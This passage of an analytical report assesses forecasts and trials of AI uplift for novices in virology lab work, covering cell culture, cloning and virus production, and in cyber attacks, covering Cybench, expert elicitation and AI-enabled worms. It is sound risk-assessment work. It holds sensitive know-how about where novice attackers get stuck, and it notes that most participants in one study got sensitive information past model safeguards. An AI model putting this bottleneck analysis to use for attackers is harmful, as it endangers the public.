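| B | 12% | 15% | 1.25 |
| C | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |

The three forecasters' median forecasts are 12% and 27%, the same as the real panel's, which gives a ratio of 2.25. But two of the three expected AI to help by a third or less, and the median of the three individual ratios is 1.33. Parry and colleagues published the group medians without each person's ratio, so 2.25 is only a rough guide to how much help the panel expected.

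### Estimates for the separate tasks

Parry and colleagues scored the forecasters on 12 questions about the trial but published medians only for completion of all three core tasks. The nearest thing to forecasts for the individual tasks is the set of figures Hong and colleagues used to decide how many people to recruit, based on simulations of the core tasks.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
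|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners were almost exactly right about unaided cell culture, and they correctly predicted that the fewest people would complete virus production. They were off by 40 points on unaided cloning, which they had expected to be the easiest of the three tasks. They also expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the results came out in the opposite order. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant in the full analysis, so that order could partly be due to chance, but the error on unaided cloning is much too large to be explained that way.

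The overall success rate is also hard to derive from the rates for each task. Multiplying the internet group's three actual rates gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks. People who managed one task were more likely to manage the others, partly because participants could start virus production only after keeping cells alive. The planners partly allowed for this by assuming that success at cell culture and virus production were correlated. Without that assumption, their figure for the internet group would have been 13% instead of 18.8%.

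Because the trial was sized using these optimistic figures, it had less statistical power than planned. If the success rates had been 18.8% and 40.4%, as expected, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the baseline rate the team found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% probability would take roughly 350 people per group. Although the designers had piloted the tasks and consulted experts, their forecasts were less accurate than the survey panel's.

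### Whether superforecasters really did better

Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the groups were small. Neither group's forecasts differed significantly from those of the rest of the panel. The difference closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group, with a p-value of 0.065. Parry and colleagues also redrew the sample of forecasters at random many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. This suggests a real difference in accuracy, but there is a fair chance that another sample of experts would have ranked differently.

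Ranking individuals gives somewhat stronger evidence. The 15 most accurate people across the 12 questions were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15, which would have only about a 1.5% chance of happening if accuracy were unrelated to group. Parry and colleagues call their choice of the top fifth arbitrary, though they also tried other cut-offs.

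All 12 questions, however, concern the same 153 people. The virologists gave the highest forecasts and the results came out low, so they were likely to do badly on most questions at once. If 30% of unaided novices had finished, they would have looked like the best forecasters on the panel. The comparison shows that the virologists were too optimistic about beginners in this trial, but not that generalists forecast laboratory results better than specialists do.

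The virologists may have been optimistic because the beginners they usually meet are new students in a virology laboratory, who normally have a supervisor, a written procedure that already works, and colleagues to ask. The novices in the trial had none of these. Superforecasters know less about the work but may be more used to asking how often ambitious projects fail.

The panel as a whole overestimated how much AI would help. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that people who forecast the results of social science experiments also tend to overestimate the effect of the treatment being tested.

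### How the result changed estimates of epidemic risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the trial's result and seen one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered theirs.

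This is a small revision after such a large forecasting error. One reason is that the outbreak question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about either. Forecasters' answers about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models fit this explanation. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded (against 5% with the internet alone), and 1.3% if half succeeded.

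These three points lie close to a straight line, on which each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk. At zero success, the line gives a risk of about 0.2%. On this reading, roughly two-thirds of the 0.3% did not depend on novices' abilities, so even strong evidence that novices fail could not lower the estimate much. This also explains why a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the estimated risk.

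The answers are harder to reconcile with what the panel believed before the result, when the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. Someone with those beliefs should not be alarmed to hear that 25% had succeeded in a later trial with better models. Yet when asked to suppose a 25% success rate, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. Individual forecasters may still have been consistent, since group medians don't show how each person's answers fit together. Describing a specific result in the question may also have made people treat it as more worrying than their own forecast of nearly the same result. If so, the conditional estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, including the 1.5% for AI that matched a top team of virologists, may also be too high.

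Forecasters' accuracy in predicting the trial was also only weakly related to their estimates of the risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median of 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it, only slightly lower than the full panel in absolute terms. Estimates varied far more across the panel. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. The spread narrowed considerably in the second survey, but respondents had seen one another's answers by then, so the narrowing is weak evidence that their estimates had improved.

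### Forecasts for a repeat

After learning the result, forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. For 2026, half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%.

Those forecasts are very close to a single imprecise result, since four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The panel first expected far too much of AI and may then have relied too heavily on one result. A median of 11% in 2030 also implies that five years of progress in AI would add only about six successes per hundred novices.

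This may be too low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a later trial could find more uplift.

Active Site has committed to repeating the study. MATS's *Active Site*, a project description from a research training program, refers to "our 2026 study" and proposes combining its data with earlier studies, but does not make clear whether the 2026 study used the same design. Active Site does not appear to have published results from a repeat by early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for evidence about novices in the laboratory.

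Even an identical repeat of the trial would be a weak test of these forecasts. In a group of 77, a 7% success rate means about five successes and an 11% rate means eight or nine. Chance can easily hide a gap that small. A repeat of the same size could detect a jump to 25%, or about 19 successes.

### Lessons from one of the trial's authors

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discussed it in a post for METR, the nonprofit where he works, which evaluates AI models. He thinks the trial was informative partly because it surprised most of the forecasters, and he found it very useful to have their predictions on record beforehand. He also argues that it helped establish a baseline for what novices can do, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline is rough, because five successes out of 76 fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%. This is enough to reject the virologists'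 30% but not to choose between 7% and 12%.

Timing is a harder problem because AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about every six months to check how far companies can trust the quicker benchmark tests they apply to each model. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem.

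The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost, since the trial took four people more than a year. Adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there. But detecting an effect as small as a doubling would take more than four times as many participants and presumably cost much more.

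Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them. A trial measures both a model's ability and people's skill in using it, and many participants may be slow to learn how to get good help. Other developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. He doesn't think one trial should replace other kinds of testing.

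### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics of the trial argue that AI help for trained scientists matters more than help for novices, and will come first. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer, and may lack only one or two skills that a model could supply. If the critics are right, people with more training will have had dangerous help for some time before novices start to succeed in trials. The critics add that past biological attackers were often not novices. Graduates led the biological program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo nerve gas attack, and US investigators concluded that an Army biodefense scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

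The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause an epidemic. That is 300 would-be attackers among 300 million people, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. In Righetti's earlier model, 1% of people without scientific training and 40% of doctorate holders could make a virus with future AI coaching. That gives about three capable attackers among the untrained and 0.08 among the doctorate holders. Without AI, the shares are 0.1% and 20%, which give 0.3 and 0.04 capable attackers.

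The reply depends on both groups being equally likely to try, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. It also depends heavily on the 0.1% and 1%, which are the sort of estimates that the trial's forecasters got wrong. The trial's own figures of 6.6% and 5.2% cannot replace them, because its participants were mostly science students with a stocked laboratory, and their task was easier than making a dangerous virus.

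The two sides also disagree about what a trial is for. Testing people with partial training is better for early warning, because they are likely to benefit from AI sooner, but estimating how many people could carry out an attack also requires data on novices. The forecasts cannot resolve this disagreement because the panel's published predictions of success cover only novices. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though he expects these to be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

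## Whether hands-on skill was the step that held novices back

Only nine of the 153 people in Active Site's trial finished all three core tasks, and access to AI did not visibly raise the share. Rodriguez and colleagues, the SecureBio and RAND researchers who reanalyzed the trial in November 2026, describe two interpretations. Some commentators saw the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot pass on. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough.

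Better models will help novices little if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but could help them a great deal if they failed because of bad advice. In that case, the 2025 result is a poor guide to later years.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons is older than chatbots and comes largely from scholars of past weapons programs and of synthetic biology. They point out that living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so a group with money, materials and the right papers can still fail if it lacks experienced people. They think people with the usual worries about amateur laboratories and easily available materials overlook this.

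Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, extends the argument to language models. Delicate procedures rely on muscle memory and the senses, and Olvera argues that people learn these from a mentor at the bench, not by reading. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position in a paper posted to the University of Sussex's repository in 2023, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. For instance, a video can show a movement that a written procedure leaves out.

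SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) is the most direct attack on the traditional view. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that “tacit knowledge” covers everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
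| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgment at the bottom of this table is a barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living organisms.

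Those numbers do not show what someone could learn alone, because biology students learn from teachers, in laboratories where the procedures already work. The argument depends more on the claim about the simplest route, which is harder to check because researchers cannot ask volunteers to attempt misuse and see which skills they need.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right, missing know-how cannot be an insurmountable barrier. But a novice may not be able to follow the guidance a model gives. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) separates the question of whether tacit knowledge is the limiting factor from the question of whether AI lowers that barrier, which both sides tend to merge.

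### What earlier trials could test

The first trials with human participants could not settle either question. RAND and OpenAI each published one in 2024, and Hong and colleagues group them with studies of planning and information retrieval, whose tasks participants completed in text. A trial that ends with a written plan cannot show whether anyone could carry it out, so even a large effect would not have resolved the dispute.

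Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory then ran a laboratory pilot with ten employees who had no wet-lab experience, giving some of them ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. Over three days, the participants tried to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make a small protein from it. The researchers scored each stage separately and watched how people used the AI, the internet, the equipment and one another. The pilot was too small to measure the AI's effect, but the researchers recorded where novices got stuck. Active Site's trial did this in much more detail.

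### How far novices got at each step

Active Site's trial began with pipetting, its most purely manual exercise. Participants had to prepare 15 samples, each within 5% of the right concentration. About 78% of the internet group and 82% of the AI group eventually succeeded, and the median participant needed about three days without AI and two days with it. Both times are shorter than the weeks Jia and colleagues allow for learning manual techniques without supervision, though pipetting is only one of those techniques.

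Cell culture is a better test of the traditional view. Keeping human cells alive requires sterile technique and the ability to see whether the cells are healthy, which biologists normally learn from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at it, compared with 18% at molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces of DNA. Hong and colleagues write that unaided success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated, but their own simulations had predicted it closely, so it could have surprised only people who held the traditional view.

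The comparison between tasks is limited because cloning had a stricter standard, and participants had to make two plasmids with no errors that mattered. The tasks also opened at different times, and participants chose how to divide their effort among them. Still, anyone who thought manual work held novices back should have expected them to do worse at cell culture than at cloning.

AI also seems to have helped most with cell culture. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded, 13.6 percentage points more than in the control group (95% interval −1.8 to 28.1). Among people who attended almost every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference on the one-sided test the team had planned. The AI group also reached the goal about six days sooner on average. The group's transcripts suggest that AI helped more with cell culture because models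 gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for it, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for cloning.

Some of that benefit may have carried over to virus production, which participants could attempt only after keeping cells alive. Fourteen people in the AI group produced virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but more people in the AI group had succeeded at cell culture (53, compared with 42). If those 53 had produced virus at the internet group's rate, about 11 would have succeeded, so nearly half of the AI group's lead could come from having more people with healthy cells.

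Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. At every step except final success at cloning, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence of uplift than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead can persist through later steps. Ten of the 22 steps consist of starting a task or requesting materials, which need no manual skill. In a statistical model of each person's furthest step, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

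The comparison also depends on which steps are counted. For virus production, the team had registered an intermediate goal before the trial, and about 13% of each group reached it. The list of 22 steps uses an easier version of that goal, on which the AI group was ahead. The stepwise data therefore support only the modest conclusion that AI helped people get started and get further, with an advantage that tended to fade towards the end.

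The AI group's lead faded most clearly in cloning. Twenty-two people in that group made at least one plasmid with few or no errors, compared with 18 in the internet group. But only 12 of the 22 went on to complete both plasmids perfectly, compared with 14 of the 18. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the reversal.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that demonstration conveys sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. That is plausible and fits Revill and Jefferson's view that technology can pass on some tacit knowledge, but it also means that novices without AI already had a partial substitute for a mentor. The ranking is rough evidence because participants could choose among models from three companies, which would have split the votes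 for AI.

Heavy use of AI did not clearly help either. People who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning did predict success, with a score one standard deviation higher associated with about 1.9 times the odds. Previous biology experience made no difference. This suggests that working out what to do mattered even in the most hands-on task, though little can be learned about the value of experience from a trial that admits only beginners.

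### What the laboratory notebooks showed

Cloning began with a problem participants could solve entirely at a computer. They had the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and two target plasmids, and had to work out which fragments to join and how. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed this step because everything later depended on it and a model with enough context should have been able to help.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the trial team judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 then made both plasmids. On these figures, almost everyone who requested materials had a good plan, but about four in five failed to carry it out, which looks like a clear lack of hands-on skill.

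The original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right fragments, even if the participant had also asked for several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the notebooks to see what participants had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, including the four the trial team had already coded as wrong. Four more had the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench.

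In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) urges readers of AI evaluations to ask what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In this case, the trial team measured what people ordered, which is poor evidence of what they understood.

The correction changes the estimated value of better advice far more than it changes the overall success rate.

| AI group, cloning task | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
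|---|---|---|
| Had a workable plan, of 60 who requested materials | 56 (93%) | 29 (48%) |
| Succeeded, of those with a workable plan | 12 (21%) | 12 (41%) |
| Expected successes if all 60 had a workable plan | 13 | 25 |
| Successes if nobody with a workable plan failed at the bench | 56 | 29 |

Under the original coding, perfect advice on the plan would have added about one success, while perfect hands-on skill would have added 44. Under the new coding, the gains would be about 13 and 17. The bench work was still slightly harder than the planning, but an expert who called it the only real bottleneck would be wrong about this task.

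### Why 41% may be too high

The 41% covers only the people who chose a correct plan. Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can know whether the people with wrong plans would have failed at the bench even with correct ones, and they describe 41% as an upper limit on hands-on success. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful, able or persistent than the rest, which would also help them at the bench.

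Giving people the right plan could have raised the number who made both plasmids from 12 of 60 to roughly 18, or 30%. This assumes that the other 31 people who requested materials would have succeeded half as often with the right plan, which adds about six successes.

Coding only the last attempt could also inflate the figure. Someone might choose the right fragments, fail at the bench, conclude that the choice was wrong and switch to other fragments. That person would then be coded as having planned badly, even though their first attempt failed for practical reasons. People who succeeded are unlikely to have been left out of the 29 in this way, so these errors would remove only failures from the calculation.

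Other evidence suggests that hands-on skill was not the step that held novices back. Success required two perfect plasmids, and 22 people made at least one that was close to perfect. If all 22 were among the 29 with a workable plan, about three-quarters of those 29 had enough practical skill to make a plasmid. The share may be lower, because some of the 22 may have lacked a workable plan, using the right fragments for one plasmid but the wrong ones for the other.

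The sample is also small enough that 12 successes out of 29 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%, even before accounting for selection. The reanalysis is strong evidence that many participants had unworkable plans, which the notebooks record directly, but much weaker evidence about participants' hands-on skill.

It also leaves open how much the models contributed to participants' failures. A participant may have received bad advice, ignored good advice or never asked. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, but that both groups made correct requests at similar rates. To learn whether AI misled people or only failed to correct their mistakes, researchers would need to compare the fragments that both groups used.

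### What 2026 models do with the same problem

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. For the cloning problem, a 2026 model recommended the right fragments and method, both of which an older model had got wrong. The older models also performed much worse when prompts were poorly written, which matters particularly for novices because they may not know which details a model needs.

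If advice of this quality had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the cloning task, instead of 16%. If, more cautiously, we assume the others would have succeeded half as often, the figure is about 23%. Either would be a substantial gain, but most people would still fail.

Those figures apply only if novices ask for the advice and follow it, and they cover a single task. A participant who cloned both plasmids would still have to keep cells alive and produce virus, so the share completing all three tasks could rise by much less. Even so, the forecasters who expected only 7% of a 2026 AI group to finish did not have this evidence that so many failures began with a wrong plan.

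### Uplift on computer-based tasks

Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, found a much larger effect in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

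The study had two groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet-only conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The comparison with experts seems to be based on the first group, because the expert scores come from the written tests. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which may account for part of the novices' lead.

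The absolute scores are less impressive than the ratio. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives them as 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a ratio of 3.4, and the study itself puts the largest gain on any single test at about fourfold, so the 4.16 figure probably comes from a statistical adjustment rather than from dividing the raw scores. Even with AI, novices got most answers wrong. They could still beat specialists because specialists also score low on such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight.

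AI added surprisingly similar amounts in the two trials, about 12 percentage points on the computer-based problems and 13.6 at cell culture. The ratios of aided to unaided performance, 4.16 and 1.25, are far apart mainly because unaided novices rarely solved the computer problems but usually kept cells alive. The similarity in percentage points may be a coincidence, since the cell culture estimate is imprecise and a point on a written test is not equivalent to a point in a laboratory. Even so, the gap between the ratios should not be used to measure how much of AI's benefit is lost in laboratory work.

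Both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. Difficulty with hands-on work may have limited the benefit in the laboratory, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation. According to the cloning notebooks, about half of the people who requested materials went wrong at a step they could have done on a computer.

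A more likely part of the explanation is that novices have to define far more of the problem themselves in a laboratory than in a written test. The computer-based study found a related loss of performance, with models working alone often scoring higher than novices using them. Refusals were probably not the main reason, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Novices were failing to get, recognize or use the models' best answers, even in a study with no laboratory work.

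Hong and colleagues likewise suggest that novices may lack the background to judge an answer or follow it up. This missing expertise belongs with the judgment at the bottom of Jia and colleagues' table, not with manual skill. People could therefore claim that the trial confirmed or refuted the view that tacit knowledge holds novices back, depending on whether they use the term for both kinds of expertise or only for manual skill.

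### What would locate the bottleneck

The evidence does not support a single bottleneck. Most novices learned to pipette and more than half learned to keep cells alive, so basic manual skill stopped fewer people than the traditional view implies. In cloning, bad plans and bench failures prevented about the same number of successes. Virus production is harder to interpret because few people completed it and no comparable study of the notebooks separates planning errors from practical ones. None of the tasks tested the judgment built over years that both sides regard as hard to acquire, or the work of combining separate steps into one project.

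Forecasts of AI's effect should therefore not treat laboratory work as a fixed obstacle that advice cannot reduce. Part of that work consists of choices, and models have improved at those. But the 41% limits what better advice could achieve in a trial like this one. Many novices with a perfect plan would still fail unless models also improved their technique or helped them diagnose failed attempts.

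A future trial could separate these causes by giving a random half of its participants a correct written plan. Practical skill would be the main obstacle if they did little better than the rest, while planning would account for much of the failure if their success rate doubled. Randomizing access to AI as well would show whether AI still helps once people know what to do. The plan's effect should be easier to detect than the effect in the original trial. By the standard sample-size formula, about 110 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cloning success from 16% to 32%.

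Researchers could also ask an experienced technician to carry out the novices' plans. If the technician failed too, the plan was probably bad, but success where the novice had failed would suggest that the novice lacked practical skill. This would avoid the selection problem in the 41% figure, because the technician would test every novice's plan, including the plans of those who gave up early.

Even without these additions, better records would help. A trial would need to log the materials and method used in every attempt, not only the last, and code them the same way for both groups. It would also need to link each attempt to the advice that preceded it, so that researchers could tell a wrong answer from a right answer that the participant misunderstood or ignored. Righetti's post for METR lists this as an unsolved practical problem, since someone has to search hundreds of pages of conversation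 for the model's errors. Rodriguez and colleagues made the search manageable by choosing one step with a known correct answer, and a trial could be designed to include several such steps.

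## Expert judgments about cyber attacks made before Claude Mythos

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would score by the end of the year on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises from professional competitions. The best score at the time was 35%, and the median forecast was 62%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later scored the forecasts and found that models had reached 82%.

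Other groups of experts made harder judgments that year about which steps of a cyber attack AI would make easier and how much damage would result. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. Test results since then are a good check on the experts' views about AI's abilities, but a much weaker check on their damage estimates.

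### One-year forecasts of benchmark scores

AI Digest, a website about AI developments, ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

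| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

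The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI treats Cybench as the one clear failure, although the OSWorld forecast was also more than 12 points too low. The Cybench error amounts to eight of the benchmark's 40 tasks.

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the error. Some respondents wrote that the exercises were hard but did not extrapolate from the scores models had already achieved. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

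The second reason concerns whether companies would publish their results. Someone who expected models to solve 80% of the exercises, but thought no company would publish that result, could reasonably have forecast 60%. The survey asked for a single number, so its results don't show how many people reasoned this way.

The forecast seems to have been off by only a few months. The best Cybench score that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists for October 2025 is Claude Sonnet 4.5's, given as 55% in one passage and 60% in another. If those scores are comparable with the survey's, the median forecast was about right in October and 20 points too low by the end of December. The experts who predicted when AI would match virologists were off by five years or more, but the Cybench forecasters had an easier task, since they were looking only a year ahead and the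 survey showed them current scores.

The same respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity danger from low to medium, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high. OpenAI raised both ratings. These increases are not enough to support Epoch AI's conclusion that respondents underestimated how much models help non-experts with biology, because a company's rating is partly a decision about caution, and an event with a 30% chance is not very surprising when it happens. In Active Site's trial, models helped non-experts with biology less than forecasters had expected.

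### From hacking exercises to an attacker's chances

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked security experts to translate Cybench scores into an attacker's chances of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that covered one step of an attack on a large company. In the scenario, a criminal group has already tricked its way into the company's systems and must create malicious software and get it working there.

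The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. They then showed the experts five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty and asked how likely the group would be to succeed if each were the hardest one the group's AI model could solve. They ranked difficulty by how long the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

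The experts thought the best models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If the other steps stayed the same, the second increase would make the whole attack 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

These figures come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Some participants also felt pushed to give a higher number each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

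The two groups of experts disagreed. One thought that a model that solves hard exercises would help criminals a great deal, because many of them have limited technical skill. The other thought that real attacks are messier than the exercises, which are neat, isolated problems, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model. On the fourth task, the three people in the first group who answered all settled on 55% or 60%. One member of the second group began at 35%.

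The question specified what the model could do, so the two groups' disagreement was about what an exercise shows. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind would not resolve it, and recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example with uplift trials. But the groups had separate discussions, so part of the gap may reflect who happened to speak persuasively in each.

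Solving time was also an imperfect guide to how useful a model would be. The fastest human team took 123 minutes to solve the third task and 42 minutes to solve the second, but none of the three people in the first group who answered about both tasks gave a higher chance of success for the third. One of them thought the third task was more tedious than the second but needed less creativity.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

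SaferAI's larger Delphi study covered a whole attack, in which a moderately capable criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The model of the attack has ten factors, including the number of criminal groups, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI ability, making about 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. They revised their answers after a workshop led by superforecasters.

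Some factors depended on Cybench scores and others on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. BountyBench was much harder for models, and the best score the researchers cite on it was 12.5%.

As the benchmark tasks got harder, the experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage, but their disagreement about the chance of success at each step did not grow. The researchers warn that this may be because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The steady spread of the probability estimates is therefore only weak evidence that the experts agreed about how much AI helps with each step.

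The contrast still affects the final risk estimate because the factors are multiplied together. If one expert puts the chance of success at a step at 60% and another at 75%, the second expert's risk estimate is 25% higher, other things being equal. If the first also expects AI to double the number of attackers and the second expects a tenfold increase, the second's estimate is more than six times the first's. Most of that disagreement is about how people will behave, which a hacking benchmark does not measure.

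The nine experts varied in how well they recognized their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from the others' should usually give a wider range. The correlation between an answer's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since all nine could be wrong together.

Some answers were also odd. One expert gave an AI-assisted estimate that was only a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. Such slips are understandable in a questionnaire this long, but with only nine experts on the panel, each one has a large effect on the results. SaferAI used language models instead of experts for its other eight scenarios and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

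### When models solve the whole benchmark

This kind of mapping is meant to stay useful as AI improves. When a new model comes out, an analyst finds the hardest task it can solve and looks up the experts' estimate for that task, without consulting them again. This works only while the benchmark still has tasks that models cannot solve.

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, the best model solved 82% at the end of 2025, and Mythos Preview solved essentially all of it in April 2026. SaferAI had prepared estimates for this "saturated" case, but its mapping gives every later model the same estimates, however much better that model is.

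The figure also becomes harder to interpret. The experts in the pilot pictured a model that was near its limit on a five-and-a-half-hour task. A model that solves such a task easily can probably do much more than they imagined. If they were right about how solving exercises translates into successful attacks, 40% to 65% is now better read as a minimum. But if the more sceptical group was right, saturation might be only weak evidence that a model can help with real attacks.

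Nobody can yet tell which group was closer, even though the condition they considered has come about. That would require data on how often criminal groups succeed at that step with and without such a model. The 25% baseline was itself an estimate. Extending the mapping to harder tasks would mean convening experts again, and their new answers would be equally hard to check.

### The worm report's bottleneck

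Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied a narrower danger in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They considered worms that destroy or lock data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

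They identify one main bottleneck, developing what they call an elite exploit. An exploit is a way to take advantage of a software flaw. An elite one works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive remote control, and spreads without anyone having to click on anything.

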